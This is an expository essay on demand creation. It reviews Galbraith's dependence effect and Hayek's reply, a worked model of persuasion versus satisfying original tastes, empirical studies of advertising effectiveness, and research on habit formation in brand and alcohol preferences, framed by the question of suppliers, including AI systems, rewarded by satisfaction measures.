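# Demand creation in markets and what it implies for AI systems rewarded by user satisfaction

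## Galbraith's claim that production creates wants, and Hayek's reply

Demand creation is anything a supplier does that makes people want its product more, other than improving the product or lowering its price. Advertising is the familiar form, but a free sample or a spice company's cookery class can have the same effect. Economists have argued about demand creation since the middle of the twentieth century because the usual case for markets starts from what people want. In that account, firms compete to supply what people want, the firms that do so most cheaply earn the most, and customers end up better off. If a firm can also change what its customers want, it may earn just as much while leaving their original wants unmet.

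The question now applies to software as well. Companies tune recommender systems, the programs that pick what a person sees next on a video or shopping site, to increase clicks and viewing time, and they train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of the answers. Clicks, viewing time, ratings, sales and return visits are all satisfaction measures, meaning observable signals on which a supplier's reward depends. Such a measure may rise because customers got more of what they already valued, or because of a taste change, which is a change in what a person values rather than in what they know about a product.

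The Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave the best-known statement of the worry in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that the process of production creates the wants it satisfies, and called this the "dependence effect". Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-school economist and 1974 Nobel laureate, replied in a three-page article in the *Southern Economic Journal* (1961), which DiLorenzo (2025) reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century*.

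### The dependence effect

Galbraith attacked the reasoning economists used to justify more output no matter how much there already was. In a poor country, more production needs no such justification because it feeds hungry people. In a rich country, the extra output is largely more stylish cars and more elaborate entertainment, so an economist who calls for more of it has to explain why it still matters. According to Galbraith, economists relied on two propositions about consumer demand. The first is that wants do not become noticeably less urgent as a person satisfies more of them, or at least that nobody can show that they do. The second is that wants come from the consumer's own personality, so economists can take them as given and need not ask how they arose.

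The claim that wants stay urgent is hard to reconcile with diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before. Water is cheap and diamonds are expensive because people have plenty of water and very few diamonds, so one more diamond adds more satisfaction than one more bucket of water. The principle also seems to imply that as an economy grows, further growth matters less and less, because people buy bread first and, once they have enough, move on to things they presumably wanted less.

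Economists avoided this implication by declining to call some goods necessary and others frivolous, and by pointing out that new kinds of goods keep arriving, whose satisfactions have not yet begun to diminish. But mainly they refused to compare one person's satisfactions at different dates. A man who once gained a roof that did not leak now gains cable television. He has changed in the meantime, so no measurement can show that the television pleases him less than the roof did. Galbraith found this contrary to common sense but admitted that he could not disprove it, since no one could prove that envy of a neighbour's new car hurts less than hunger.

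So in chapter 11 Galbraith attacked the claim that wants are given, rather than the claim about urgency. He argued that a want can justify the production that meets it only if that production did not create the want. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, or chamber pots, or orange squash. However odd the passion, it torments him, and other people do well to find him the goods that relieve it. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and every effort to satisfy them made them work harder, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons.

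It doesn't matter in this story how odd the want is, and Galbraith said explicitly that wants with frivolous or even immoral origins can still deserve satisfaction. The man has a second remedy in only one of the two versions. If the demons come from outside, only goods can relieve him. If he breeds the demons himself, he can also stop breeding them, so the relief he gets from goods no longer proves that he was right to keep producing the goods.

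Galbraith's image of a man who breeds his own demons fits a market poorly in one respect. The man suffers from the demons and so has a reason to stop breeding them, whereas a firm that creates wants in its customers profits from satisfying them. Another of Galbraith's images is closer to this case. In it, a humanitarian raises money for more hospital beds and fails to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full.

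In Galbraith's account, production creates wants in two ways. The passive way is emulation, in which people come to want what their neighbours buy. Galbraith cited John Maynard Keynes, who had distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have from needs whose satisfaction makes them feel superior to their neighbours. Keynes thought the second kind might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living. Galbraith also cited James Duesenberry, a theorist of consumer behaviour, who argued that the desire for superior goods takes on a force of its own in a society that makes a higher standard of living one of its main goals. As output rises, people own more, so each person must own more to keep the same standing, even if nobody intends this effect.

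The active route is advertising and salesmanship, whose central function, Galbraith wrote, is to create wants that did not exist before. A firm planning a new product also plans a campaign for it, and a firm that wants to sell more has to expand its advertising budget as well as its factory. In later editions he put total advertising expenditure at about $110 billion in 1987, after growth of about $6 billion a year. He acknowledged that not all of this money went on creating wants. He also thought that if an advertiser can talk people into wanting something, they cannot have needed it badly, since a hungry man does not have to be told that he needs food.

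From this Galbraith cautiously concluded that economists may no longer assume that people are better off when production is higher. Their welfare may be the same, because higher production comes with more want creation and so with more wants to satisfy. A little later he argued more boldly that there would be no demand for a substantial part of what the economy produces if advertising and salesmanship did not create it, and that without them these goods therefore have zero utility. If this part is the marginal part, the last and least important output, then the marginal utility of the economy's total output is also zero without advertising and salesmanship.

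### Hayek's reply

Hayek accepted much of Galbraith's account of where wants come from, but he called this conclusion "a complete non sequitur". He wrote that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and that they learn to desire everything else by seeing others enjoy it. But he argued that if a desire is unimportant because it was learned, then the whole cultural achievement of mankind is unimportant too.

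Hayek's main example is literature. Nobody would want novels in a world without them, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen, Anthony Trollope and C. P. Snow was not, in Galbraith's phrase, "original with" himself. Schools try to instil a taste for literature in children, and even employ writers to do it. Galbraith's reasoning implies that a love of poetry learned from a teacher has no value apart from the teaching, a conclusion Hayek thought absurd.

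In his introduction to the reprint, DiLorenzo attributes to Galbraith the view that only innate needs count, which almost any learned pleasure would refute. Galbraith's actual condition was narrower. He required that a want not come from the same process that satisfies it. Hayek's example of novels challenges even this condition. Writers and publishers create the taste for novels by producing them, just as the makers of a new breakfast cereal create the taste for the cereal, yet most people would still say that novels are worth having. A defender of Galbraith can answer that a taste for literature is good to acquire and a taste for the cereal is not, but he is then judging the two tastes on their merits rather than by their origin.

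Hayek was less receptive to the argument from emulation. He thought Keynes's two kinds of need were extreme cases, with most of civilised life lying between them. In his view, most of the things people want give them pleasures that they would not know without their culture and that have little to do with outdoing anyone. He also argued that even if some spending were only an effort to keep up with the neighbours, it would not show that people had more income than they could sensibly use. Some Europeans, he recalled, used to go short of food in order to dress respectably, which may have been misguided but did not mean they had money to spare. People whom others persuade to spend unwisely may still have important unmet needs.

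Galbraith had written that wants "depend on" production or are its "fruits", which implied but did not state that producers determine what consumers want. Hayek agreed that producers influence wants. He wrote that someone without firm habits in some field tends to find out what he wants by looking at what his neighbours do and at displays of goods, including those in catalogues and advertisements, and then choosing what he likes best. Every producer tries to steer that choice, but how far each succeeds also depends on what all the others do and on many influences that no producer controls. Producers' efforts are uncoordinated and together make up only one element of the surroundings that shape a person's tastes.

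Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want. But he said Galbraith had not made this credible and could not have, because it is not true. He argued that the consumer still chooses among the offers of all the rival producers, and that even if each consumer came under pressure from only one producer, the much more powerful example of other people would soon offset the harm.

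The concession is brief but important, because with it Hayek gave up the idea that his objection holds for every possible producer. His literature example is a point of logic and would hold in any economy, but his denial that producers determine wants is a factual claim about markets where many sellers push customers toward different things, no seller controls much of what a customer sees, and the customer has friends who buy other things. The reassurance weakens where those conditions fail, and not all of it is equally strong to begin with. Other people's example offsets a producer's pressure when they have come under different pressures. When the same producer has already won them over, their example adds to its influence, and Hayek noted that the customers a producer has swayed go on to influence the rest.

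Hayek ended his reply with politics. Galbraith wanted a larger share of output to go to public services such as schools, parks and clean streets. Hayek read the dependence effect as an attempt to prove scientifically that the state may override how people choose to spend their incomes, and he thought that refuting it also removed the justification for coercion. This political question is separate from whether firms create wants, since someone could accept that they do and still think that governments would do worse.

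### What survives on each side

Galbraith's bold conclusion fails, because the fact that a want was contrived doesn't show that it is worthless or weak. His remark about the hungry man shows at most that hungry people don't need persuading to eat. Hayek's impoverished gentlefolk are a counterexample to the rest of the remark, since they had learned to want respectability and wanted it more than food.

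Galbraith's cautious conclusion, that an economist who sees output rise and tastes shift with it cannot infer a gain in welfare, holds up better. Hayek showed that wants created by production can be important, but not that they always are, or that satisfying them leaves people better off than they would have been with neither the want nor the product. Hayek also remarked that people can be persuaded to spend unwisely while important needs of theirs go unmet. This suggests a better complaint than the one Galbraith made, because satisfying a contrived want may be worth something and still take money away from something worth more.

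Later writers have defended each man. In *The Dependence Effect, Consumption and Happiness*, Dutt (2008) considered the objections that firms cannot create wants without the consumer's consent, that people may gain from consuming more even when others created their wants, and that more consumption helps everyone by expanding total demand. Drawing on research into income and happiness and on a model of growth and distribution, he concluded that Galbraith's analysis withstands all of them. Happiness data can help show whether people in rich countries gain much from further consumption, but they are less direct evidence of the reason. Even without persuasion by firms, happiness could stay flat as consumption rises because neighbours compete with each other or because people get used to what they have.

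Douglas (2016), in *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare*, uses the dependence effect to argue for redistribution. The British economist A. C. Pigou had argued for moving wealth from rich to poor, and critics replied that nobody can prove that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Douglas argues that the dependence effect supports a version of Pigou's case that needs no such comparison. Roughly, if the last things a rich person buys only satisfy wants that sellers created, society could save the resources used to create those wants and make the goods, without leaving the rich person worse off. This argument has the same weakness as Galbraith's, since it works only for wants that would not have existed without the sellers' efforts.

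David Prychitko, one of Hayek's successors, reopened the question in "Why Are There No Hayekian Critics of Consumerism?", a chapter in Haeffele, Stein and Storr's collection *Hayek's Tensions*. He says he aims to go beyond Hayek's 1961 article.

The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market publisher in London, makes a harsher complaint in its *Free-market critique of The Affluent Society and other works*. It argues that Galbraith's analysis yields no predictions about firms or industries that anyone has checked and found correct. The criticism is aimed at his work as a whole, but it partly applies to chapter 11. Large advertising budgets show that firms expect advertising to be profitable, but measurement is needed to find out how much it changes what people buy, and whether it creates a want or merely moves customers from one brand to another.

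His opponents relied on anecdote too. In the introduction to the 1998 edition, Galbraith recalled that textbook authors answered him with the Edsel, a radically new Ford car that the public would not buy. The Edsel supports Hayek's point that no producer can dictate wants, but it is weak evidence of how often producers succeed in shifting them. Even a moderate success rate would make the attempt worthwhile.

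### A narrower claim

The claim that can be tested, case by case, is about incentives. A supplier rewarded for measured satisfaction gains from changing people's tastes when changing them and serving the new ones takes fewer resources than serving the old ones. This can be true even if most wants are not contrived and contrived wants have value. The supplier only has to shift people's wants far enough, using few enough resources; it does not have to determine them in Hayek's sense.

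Taste change is one of four ways to raise a satisfaction measure. A supplier can also improve what it offers, by selling a better loaf or the same loaf for less money, which is what people have in mind when they praise markets. It can give people information. Someone who has never heard of a folding bicycle, and who would find one useful on the train, may buy one after seeing an advertisement, without any change in his tastes. A taste change alters how much people value something, as when music lessons turn a bored child into a keen listener, or a campaign makes people ashamed of shoes they had been content with. Finally, a supplier can make it hard to stop. A telephone company that charges a cancellation fee keeps customers who no longer care for the service, and so does the seller of a drug with painful withdrawal symptoms.

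Galbraith and Hayek both failed to distinguish information from changes in taste. Hayek's consumer who looks through catalogues and picks what he likes best is gathering information, whereas the tastes of his schoolchild who comes to love poetry have changed. Galbraith counted the launch campaign for a new product as want creation, though much of its effect may be to tell people that the product exists. The distinction matters because information helps people get what they already value, while a change in taste replaces the standard for judging whether they have got it.

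That leaves two standards for judging an outcome, the tastes a person had before the supplier's influence (original tastes) and the tastes they have after it (resulting tastes). The same outcome can look good by one standard and bad by the other.

### Two goods and the price of persuasion

Suppose a supplier can sell a customer one of two goods. Good A is worth 10 to the customer and costs 6 to make. Good B is worth 3 and costs 1. The supplier can spend 2 on persuasion to raise B's worth in the customer's eyes from 3 to 8. For simplicity, assume also that the supplier can charge whatever the good is worth to the customer and that no rival offers A.

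| What the supplier does | Worth to the customer when buying | Total cost | Value less cost, by resulting tastes | Value less cost, by original tastes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sells A | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Sells B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Persuades, then sells B | 8 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | 3 − 3 = 0 |

Without persuasion, the supplier sells A and earns 4, which is also the highest combined gain for supplier and customer. With persuasion, it sells B and earns 5. Their combined gain rises from 4 to 5 when judged by the customer's new tastes, but falls from 4 to 0 when judged by the original ones, because the customer has paid 8 for something worth 3 and that loss of 5 cancels the supplier's gain.

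Making B instead of A saves the supplier 5 in production costs, but even a persuaded customer values B at only 8, against 10 for A. The switch therefore gains the supplier 3 before the cost of persuasion, so persuasion pays only if it costs less than 3. A supplier rewarded only for the customer's rating, regardless of cost, would keep selling A, so the temptation to switch depends on both the rating and the cost.

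The same calculation can account for Hayek's point that no producer can be sure of success. Suppose persuasion works only some of the time, and the customer still buys A when it fails. Success raises the supplier's earnings on the sale by 3 (from 4 to 7, before the cost of persuading), so an attempt that costs 2 is worth making if it succeeds more than two times in three. If the new taste lasts for ten purchases, each success brings in 30 instead of 3, and the same attempt is worth making if it succeeds more than once in fifteen times. A supplier can therefore be far from determining what people want and still profit from trying, provided the tastes it creates last.

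Neither standard is enough on its own to judge the result. If B is a shelf of novels and the persuasion is a term of teaching, the figures are the same as before, so the teaching was a waste by the customer's original tastes. Few people who have come to love reading would accept that. But judging by the resulting tastes is too lenient. In this example, it justifies any persuasion that costs less than 3, whether B is poetry or a slot machine, because the persuaded customer's approval is what the supplier paid for. Choosing between the standards requires facts that aren't in the table, such as whether the customer would have agreed to the change beforehand, or whether the taste lasts after the efforts to maintain it stop.

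An observer also can't tell from the satisfaction measure which standard applies. Suppose the supplier's records show that, after an outlay of 2, a customer who used to pay 3 for B now pays 8. The supplier may have improved B until it was worth 8, or told a customer who had underrated B what it could do. It may have changed the customer's tastes. Or B may still be worth 3 to the customer, and the supplier has made giving it up cost the customer another 5. The supplier's profit is 5 in all four cases, but value less cost, judged by the customer's original tastes, is 5 only if the supplier improved B or informed the customer. It is 0 if the supplier changed the customer's tastes or made it costly to stop.

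## Advertising: how much it changes what people buy

Economists have measured advertising more than any other form of demand creation, but they began studying it late. In the nineteenth century they mostly studied perfect competition, in which buyers know every price and quality, have fixed preferences, and so have no reason to respond to an advertisement. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, sorts the explanations of why real buyers do respond into three accounts: advertising persuades people, informs them, or complements the product by adding to what buyers get from it.

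### Three accounts of why people respond

The persuasive account prevailed in the first half of the twentieth century. It holds that advertising changes tastes, makes similar products seem different and makes buyers loyal to a brand. Loyal buyers will pay more, so prices should rise where firms advertise. New firms should also find it harder to enter the market, because they have to overcome loyalty that established firms have already paid to build.

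Chicago School economists developed the informative account in the 1960s, and its predictions are the opposite. Advertisements save buyers time in finding out what is for sale, where and at what price. Buyers who know of more sellers switch more readily, which pushes prices down, and new firms can advertise to make themselves known. Even an advertisement with no facts in it may inform people, since they can take the firm's willingness to pay for it as a sign that the product is good.

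In the complementary account, tastes stay fixed and people may learn nothing, but the advertisement makes the product worth more to them. Someone who values prestige gets more out of a watch that everybody has seen advertised.

*What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2010) expresses the three accounts as rules for when a customer buys. Let u be what the product is worth to the customer, p its price and C the content of the advertisement. If advertising has no effect, the customer buys whenever u − p is above zero.

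| Account | The customer buys when | What the advertisement changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | expected u, given C, minus expected p, given C, is above zero | What the customer expects the product to be worth and to cost |
| Complement | u(product, product × C) − p is above zero | What the product is worth to the customer |
| Persuasion | D(u, C) − p is above zero | D, the value the customer acts on, while the true value stays at u |

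In this table, persuasion means that an advertisement leads the customer to act against their tastes, which stay the same. In the older persuasive account, advertising changes the tastes themselves, so u changes too.

In Bagwell's reading of the evidence, no single account of advertising holds in every market. Some advertising clearly informs. Anand and Shachar (2011), in *Advertising, the matchmaker*, studied advertisements for television shows and pointed out that an informative one can make a viewer less likely to watch, because it can reveal that the show is not for them. That is hard to explain if advertising only persuades. But some advertisements inform more than others. *Information content of advertising*, a study of painkiller advertisements, found that those of larger brands contained less information, and that those comparing a product with a rival contained more than those that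 only praised it.

### Which tastes to judge by

When advertising changes people's tastes, an economist judging whether it benefits society has to choose between their tastes before the advertising and their tastes after it. Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, looked for a result that would hold under either standard. They concluded that firms supply too much of this kind of advertising in a wide range of plausible circumstances, even when it is judged by people's tastes afterward and the firm's profits are counted as a gain to society.

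For example, suppose a monopolist sells 100 units at $10 each, and each unit costs $6 to make. It then spends $50 on advertising, which lets it sell 105 units at $10.40. Its profit before advertising rises from $400 to $462, so it is $12 better off after paying for the campaign. Judged by customers' new tastes, the five extra units are worth about $10.40 each, and they cost $6 each to make, which is a gain of $22. The campaign cost $50, so customers and the firm together are $28 worse off. The $40 difference between the two results is the extra 40 cents customers pay on each of the 100 units they were already buying, which the firm counts as a gain but is only a transfer from customers.

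For a small increase in advertising, this gives

change in welfare = change in profit − (units sold × rise in price).

A firm that maximises profit advertises until one more dollar of advertising adds nothing to profit. The first term on the right is then zero, so if advertising raises the price, the firm is already advertising too much. The result is even worse judged by the customers' original tastes, because by those tastes the five extra units were worth less than $10 each.

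Carl Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare: Comment*, objected that this works only if there is one consumer. With many consumers, an advertisement can also change who gets the product. If 20 of the 100 units go to newly persuaded people who value them at $12, instead of to people who value them at $10, welfare rises by $40 and the loss of $28 becomes a gain of $12. Dixit and Norman had left out such gains, but they are gains only when judged by the tastes that result from the advertising. The newly persuaded buyers originally valued the product at less than $10, which is why they had not been buying it. Shapiro's objection therefore removes the result that seemed to hold by both standards, and the choice between the standards remains open.

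In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy rejected the premise that advertising changes tastes. They built on Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus* (1977), which tried to explain apparent changes of taste by changes in prices, incomes and knowledge. Becker and Murphy treated an advertisement as one more good, for which people have fixed tastes as they do for bread. If seeing more advertisements for a watch makes a person value the watch more, then the advertisements and the watch are complements, like printers and ink. In their account, the person's tastes are the same before and after the advertising, so there is no need to choose which tastes to judge it by.

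This treatment allows for advertisements that people dislike. Television viewers may sit through them only because the programmes are free, in which case the programmes are compensation for watching the advertisements. Economists can then ask whether firms supply too many or too few advertisements, as with any other good.

Becker and Murphy showed that a rise in demand after a campaign does not prove that tastes have changed, but their theory doesn't show that tastes stayed fixed either, since sales records look the same in both cases. Suppose a campaign ends and people stop caring about the advertised watch. Becker and Murphy would say that these people have lost something that went with the watch, while Galbraith would say that they are rid of a want the seller gave them. The view that advertising complements a product is more convincing for prestige goods, where other people's opinion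 is part of what the buyer pays for, than for soap or a bank loan.

### Television advertising for 288 brands

The usual measure of advertising's effect on sales is the advertising elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when a firm raises its advertising by 1%. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated it for 288 leading American brands of packaged goods, using store sales from 2010 to 2014. They counted extra sales in later weeks as well as immediate ones. The median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean 0.023, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

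A brand with the sample's median sales ($341 million a year) and median television budget ($10.5 million) would spend $1.05 million to raise that budget by 10%. At an elasticity of 0.014, its sales would rise by 0.14%, or about $480,000. If the maker keeps 30 cents of each dollar that shoppers spend, after production costs, it earns back about $143,000 and loses 86% of the extra spending. Shapiro and colleagues compare a typical week's advertising with none in that week and calculate a median loss of 88% at the same margin.

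Price affects sales far more than advertising does. The median brand's price elasticity was about −1.6, so a 1% price cut raised sales by about 1.6%. By the same estimates, the brand would have to triple its television advertising to get the same increase.

Measuring the effect of advertising is difficult because firms advertise most where and when they expect to sell most. If a maker of cold drinks advertises in July, its advertising and sales will rise together even if nobody pays attention to the advertisements. Shapiro and colleagues therefore adjusted for each store's usual sales, the season and national changes from month to month. The remaining variation in advertising was largely accidental. Television stations sell as much as 80% of their airtime well in advance, often in bulk, so how much a brand advertises in one city in a particular week depends partly on which slots are free.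 Without the adjustments, the median elasticity was 0.030, about twice as high as with them. The researchers also compared stores in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a border between television markets, and the median was again 0.014.

Earlier estimates were larger. Surveys of published studies put the average long-run elasticity above 0.15, but researchers may be more likely to publish large effects than small ones. Leonard Lodish and colleagues avoided that problem in 1995 by summarising experiments from the 1980s that randomly assigned households to see different amounts of advertising. Their average for established products was 0.05, roughly twice the mean that Shapiro and colleagues found. Shapiro and colleagues think television advertising may have become less effective since then.

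For more than 80% of the brands, a week's advertising cost more than it brought in. Only about a third made more profit with their full advertising schedule than they would have with none, though that estimate is very uncertain. In the two-goods example, persuasion was profitable only if it was cheap enough, and for most of these brands it seems not to have been. The firms had access to the same data as the researchers. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may start with too high an opinion of advertising, fail to separate its effect from seasonal changes in sales, or fear losing their jobs if their campaigns prove unprofitable. A firm that can't accurately measure what raises its profit may therefore be poor at maximizing it.

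These results are for established brands and may not carry over to new products, where people have more to learn from advertising. They also leave out the lasting effects of advertising from earlier decades. In the main estimates, the effect of an advertisement fades by 10% a week, so half of it is gone in less than seven weeks. If advertising in the 1970s made families loyal to one brand of soup and they are still loyal to it, the adjustment for each store's usual sales removes the effect of that loyalty from the estimate.

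### Search advertisements and loan letters

An experiment can avoid the problem of firms advertising where they expect to sell. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran several at the online marketplace eBay, which paid search engines to show its advertisements next to their results. They first stopped the advertisements shown to people who searched for the name eBay on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines, but kept them on Google. eBay recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks through its free link in the results, and the advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit.

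The researchers switched off advertising on searches that did not mention eBay, such as a search for a kind of guitar, in about 30% of American media markets for roughly two months. The advertisements brought in purchases from new and occasional users, but most of the money went on advertisements shown to frequent users who would have bought anyway, and eBay lost about 63 cents of every dollar it spent. Comparisons without an experiment had made the same advertising look very profitable, because people who are about to buy something are also likely to search for it. The pattern fits the informative account, since the advertisements worked mainly on people who did not already think of eBay.

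Bertrand and colleagues randomly varied the advertising letters that a South African lender sent to 53,194 former clients, offering each a new loan. The company made small, short-term loans to working people on low incomes, at standard rates of 7.75% to 11.75% a month. The letters differed in the interest rate, the deadline and eight features of the presentation. 8.5% of the clients applied.

Each cut of one percentage point in the monthly interest rate raised the share of people who applied for a loan by 0.29 percentage points. Using a photograph of an attractive woman instead of a man raised it by 0.57 points, about as much as cutting the monthly rate by two percentage points, or about a quarter. Showing one example loan instead of four and leaving out any suggested use for the money each had an effect of about the same size.

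The comparison with the interest rate makes these effects sound larger than they are. The photograph raised applications by about 7%, which matched a 25% cut in the interest rate because these clients had few other places to borrow and responded weakly to price. Cutting the rate by 1% brought in only 0.28% more applications, whereas a grocery brand that cuts its price by 1% sells about 1.6% more. Giving clients about two more weeks to apply, an actual improvement in the offer, did much more than the photograph, raising the application rate by some three percentage points.

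Luck may account for part of the result. The researchers tested thirteen content variables, and one could easily look effective by chance. If content made no difference, effects on applications as large as these would turn up about 7% of the time. Women did not respond measurably to any of the features, and the researchers had mostly failed to predict which ones would work.

Still, information alone does not easily explain the response. These clients had borrowed from the company before, so a photograph could teach them little about its loans, and a letter with one example instead of four contained less information. The extra applicants do not seem to have come from other lenders, because the content of the letters had no detectable effect on how many clients borrowed elsewhere. The letters therefore probably created some new borrowing. It is more doubtful that they changed anyone's tastes.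 A man who applied because of a pleasant face on the letter may not have valued the loan any more a month later, which fits the rule in which the customer acts on D while the true value stays at u.

Choosing a better photograph costs a lender very little, while more television time is expensive, so improving an advertisement's content may be the cheaper way to persuade. But it is hard to predict which content will work. The lender was confident that mentioning that its staff spoke the client's language would attract borrowers, but clients who got that message were, if anything, slightly less likely to apply. A firm that can test many versions can find out what works without having to predict it.

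Language models make such versions easy to write. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang et al., 2025) describes a model that Meta trained to rewrite advertisements, using clicks on earlier advertisements as the reward. In a ten-week trial with almost 35,000 advertisers, its versions got 6.7% more clicks per view than those of a model trained only to imitate good examples. The trial did not establish how many of those clicks led to purchases, and the eBay experiments are a reason not to assume that they did.

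### From one brand to the whole economy

Galbraith's claim was about all advertising together, whereas these studies measured one seller's advertising, or one company's tool for writing ads, while everyone else kept advertising. Suppose ten equal brands share a market and each can raise its sales by 1% by doubling its advertising. If the extra customers all come from the other nine brands, each of those loses about 0.11%, and total sales do not change when all ten double their advertising. If each campaign instead interests people in the product generally and raises every brand's sales by 1%, ten campaigns raise total sales by about 10%. A study of one brand would find a 1% effect in either case.

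The effect on rivals would distinguish the two cases. Shapiro and colleagues estimated how each brand's sales responded to its leading competitor's advertising, and the estimates centred on zero. That counts against the idea that rivals usually gain as much as the advertiser. But the estimates ranged widely, with a tenth below −0.125 and a tenth above 0.109, so a loss of a tenth of a percent spread over many rivals would not be visible.

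The small average effects support Hayek on one point, that a company with a familiar product cannot easily make people buy much more of it by advertising more on television. They do not show how much people would buy, or which products they would choose, if nobody advertised.

Dubois, Griffith and O'Connell (2014), in *The Effects of Banning Advertising on Demand, Supply and Welfare*, simulated a ban on all advertising for potato crisps. Their model, fitted to data on what people bought and which advertisements reached them, allowed advertising to change how much weight buyers gave to healthiness and how strongly they responded to price. In the simulation, the ban had some health benefit, but firms lowered their prices and some customers switched to other junk food, which offset part of it. The persuasive account predicts the fall in prices. Because of the switching, even the effect on a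 whole product category can overstate the effect on total consumption.

Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, used American data to test whether advertising comes before consumption or follows it in the economy as a whole. They checked whether adding past advertising to a forecast based on past consumption made it more accurate for later quarters, which they had not used to fit the models. Advertising gave no clear improvement. They found some evidence that past consumption helps to predict advertising, as one would expect if firms set their advertising budgets based on sales.

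This is evidence against the idea that swings in advertising drive swings in spending. It is weaker evidence against Galbraith, who was concerned with the level of consumption over decades. A steady volume of advertising could keep people buying 5% more every year than they otherwise would, yet not help to predict changes in consumption from one quarter to the next.

Molinari and Turino (2018) used American data to estimate a model of the economy in which households' preferences among brands depend on advertising and firms choose how much to advertise. In the model, advertising raises consumption, investment and hours worked in the long run. People work more in order to buy more, which is close to what Galbraith described. However, this conclusion depends on how Molinari and Turino assumed advertising acts on preferences. They used the data to estimate the strength of that effect, and nobody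 can observe a modern American economy without advertising to check the result. Their finding is compatible with that of Ashley and colleagues, because advertising could raise the long-run level of consumption without helping to forecast the next quarter's consumption.

If people work longer to pay for the extra consumption, they give up free time they might have preferred under their original tastes. Even if advertising did not change total consumption, it could still shift people's spending from good A to good B, as in the two-goods example.

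*Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel et al., 2019) looked at welfare more directly, combining national advertising spending with surveys of roughly a million people in 27 European countries over about three decades. Life satisfaction tended to fall after a country's advertising increased, and a doubling of spending was associated with an estimated fall of about 3%. The estimates were adjusted for national income, unemployment, people's individual circumstances and permanent differences between countries.

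These data are observational, and having a million respondents does not make up for having only 27 countries. Firms advertise more in booms, as Molinari and Turino noted, and downturns often follow booms and could lower satisfaction. Adjusting for income and unemployment removes some of that effect but may miss rising debts or disappointed expectations. Advertising also tends to grow with the number of television channels and the time people spend watching them, and more viewing could make people less satisfied even if the advertisements did not make them want anything.

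## Acquired tastes: what people keep wanting after they move or grow up

The advertising studies took each store's usual sales as given and measured changes from them. But usual sales vary a great deal from place to place, and a brand that outsells its rival two to one in one region may trail it in another. People in the two regions may have different tastes because they grew up with different products. The leading brand may also be cheaper where it leads, or have more shelf space, or advertise more. We can't tell from sales records which of these is responsible, and they may affect each other, since a shop gives more shelf space to whatever its customers already like.

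People who move help to separate the effect of past purchases from the effect of what local shops offer. A family that moves from Ohio to Texas faces Texan prices, shelves and advertisements, but its past purchases were made in Ohio. If it shops exactly like its new neighbours, the difference between the two states came from what the shops offered. If it keeps buying more of the brand that Ohioans prefer, its past still affects what it buys. Economists call it habit formation when past consumption of a good raises the present desire for it.

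### Americans who moved between states

Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The evolution of brand preferences*, combined the grocery purchases of about 38,000 American households with a survey of where their members had lived. They compared sales of the two leading brands in each of 238 kinds of packaged goods. When people moved, about 60% of the gap between the buying patterns of their old state and their new one closed at once. Half of the remaining gap took more than 20 years to close.

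Local prices, store selection and advertisements can explain the part of the gap that closes at once, because those are what change on the day of the move. Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute the remaining 40% of the geographic variation in market shares to preferences formed by past experience.

They explain the slow part with a stock of past consumption, which is roughly an average of what a person has bought before, with recent years counting for more. Suppose brand A has 70% of the two brands' sales in the old state and 40% in the new one. In a simplified version of their model, a mover's purchases are

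A's share = 0.6 × A's local share + 0.4 × A's share of the stock.

Someone who has lived in the old state for a long time arrives with a stock of 70%, so they buy A 52% of the time (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70). That is 18 points less often than before the move and 12 points more often than their new neighbours. Suppose also that each year the stock moves 5% of the way toward that year's purchases, a rate chosen here to roughly match the observed speed.

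| Years since the move | A's share of the stock | A's share of purchases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 52% |
| 10 | 62% | 49% |
| 23 | 55% | 46% |
| 50 | 47% | 43% |

The habit lasts partly because the mover still buys A more often than the neighbours do, and each of those purchases adds to the stock. If the mover bought A only as often as the neighbours did from the first day, the stock would lose half of its excess in under 14 years instead of 23.

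Most of this evidence comes from comparing people who moved at different dates, rather than following the same people for decades. If people who leave a state always liked its favourite brand less than those who stay, some of the apparent jump on arrival was there before they moved, and the past matters more than the 40% suggests. Brand preferences are very unlikely to be why people move, but people who move may well be more open to new things in general.

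### Russian men and the drinks of their youth

People born a few years apart can also start out in different markets. Mikhail Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign restricted the official supply of vodka in the second half of the 1980s, and beer became much easier to buy after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two Russian men of slightly different ages could therefore have started drinking under quite different conditions, then bought from the same shops for the next two decades.

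Kueng and Yakovlev (2021), in *The Long-Run Effects of a Public Policy on Alcohol Tastes and Mortality*, found large differences between cohorts in the share of their alcohol that was hard liquor rather than lighter drinks, long after the conditions that produced those differences had passed. The shift toward lighter drinks substantially reduced binge drinking and led to fewer deaths from alcohol. They estimate that it explains a significant part of the recent fall in male mortality.

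In their simulations, mortality falls by another 23% over the following 20 years because the new tastes last. Even if no individual changes his drink, the average changes as men who learned to drink on beer replace men who learned on vodka. An evaluation based only on what people drank while the policy was in force would miss most of this. However, the 23% is a projection, and it depends on the younger men keeping their tastes as they age.

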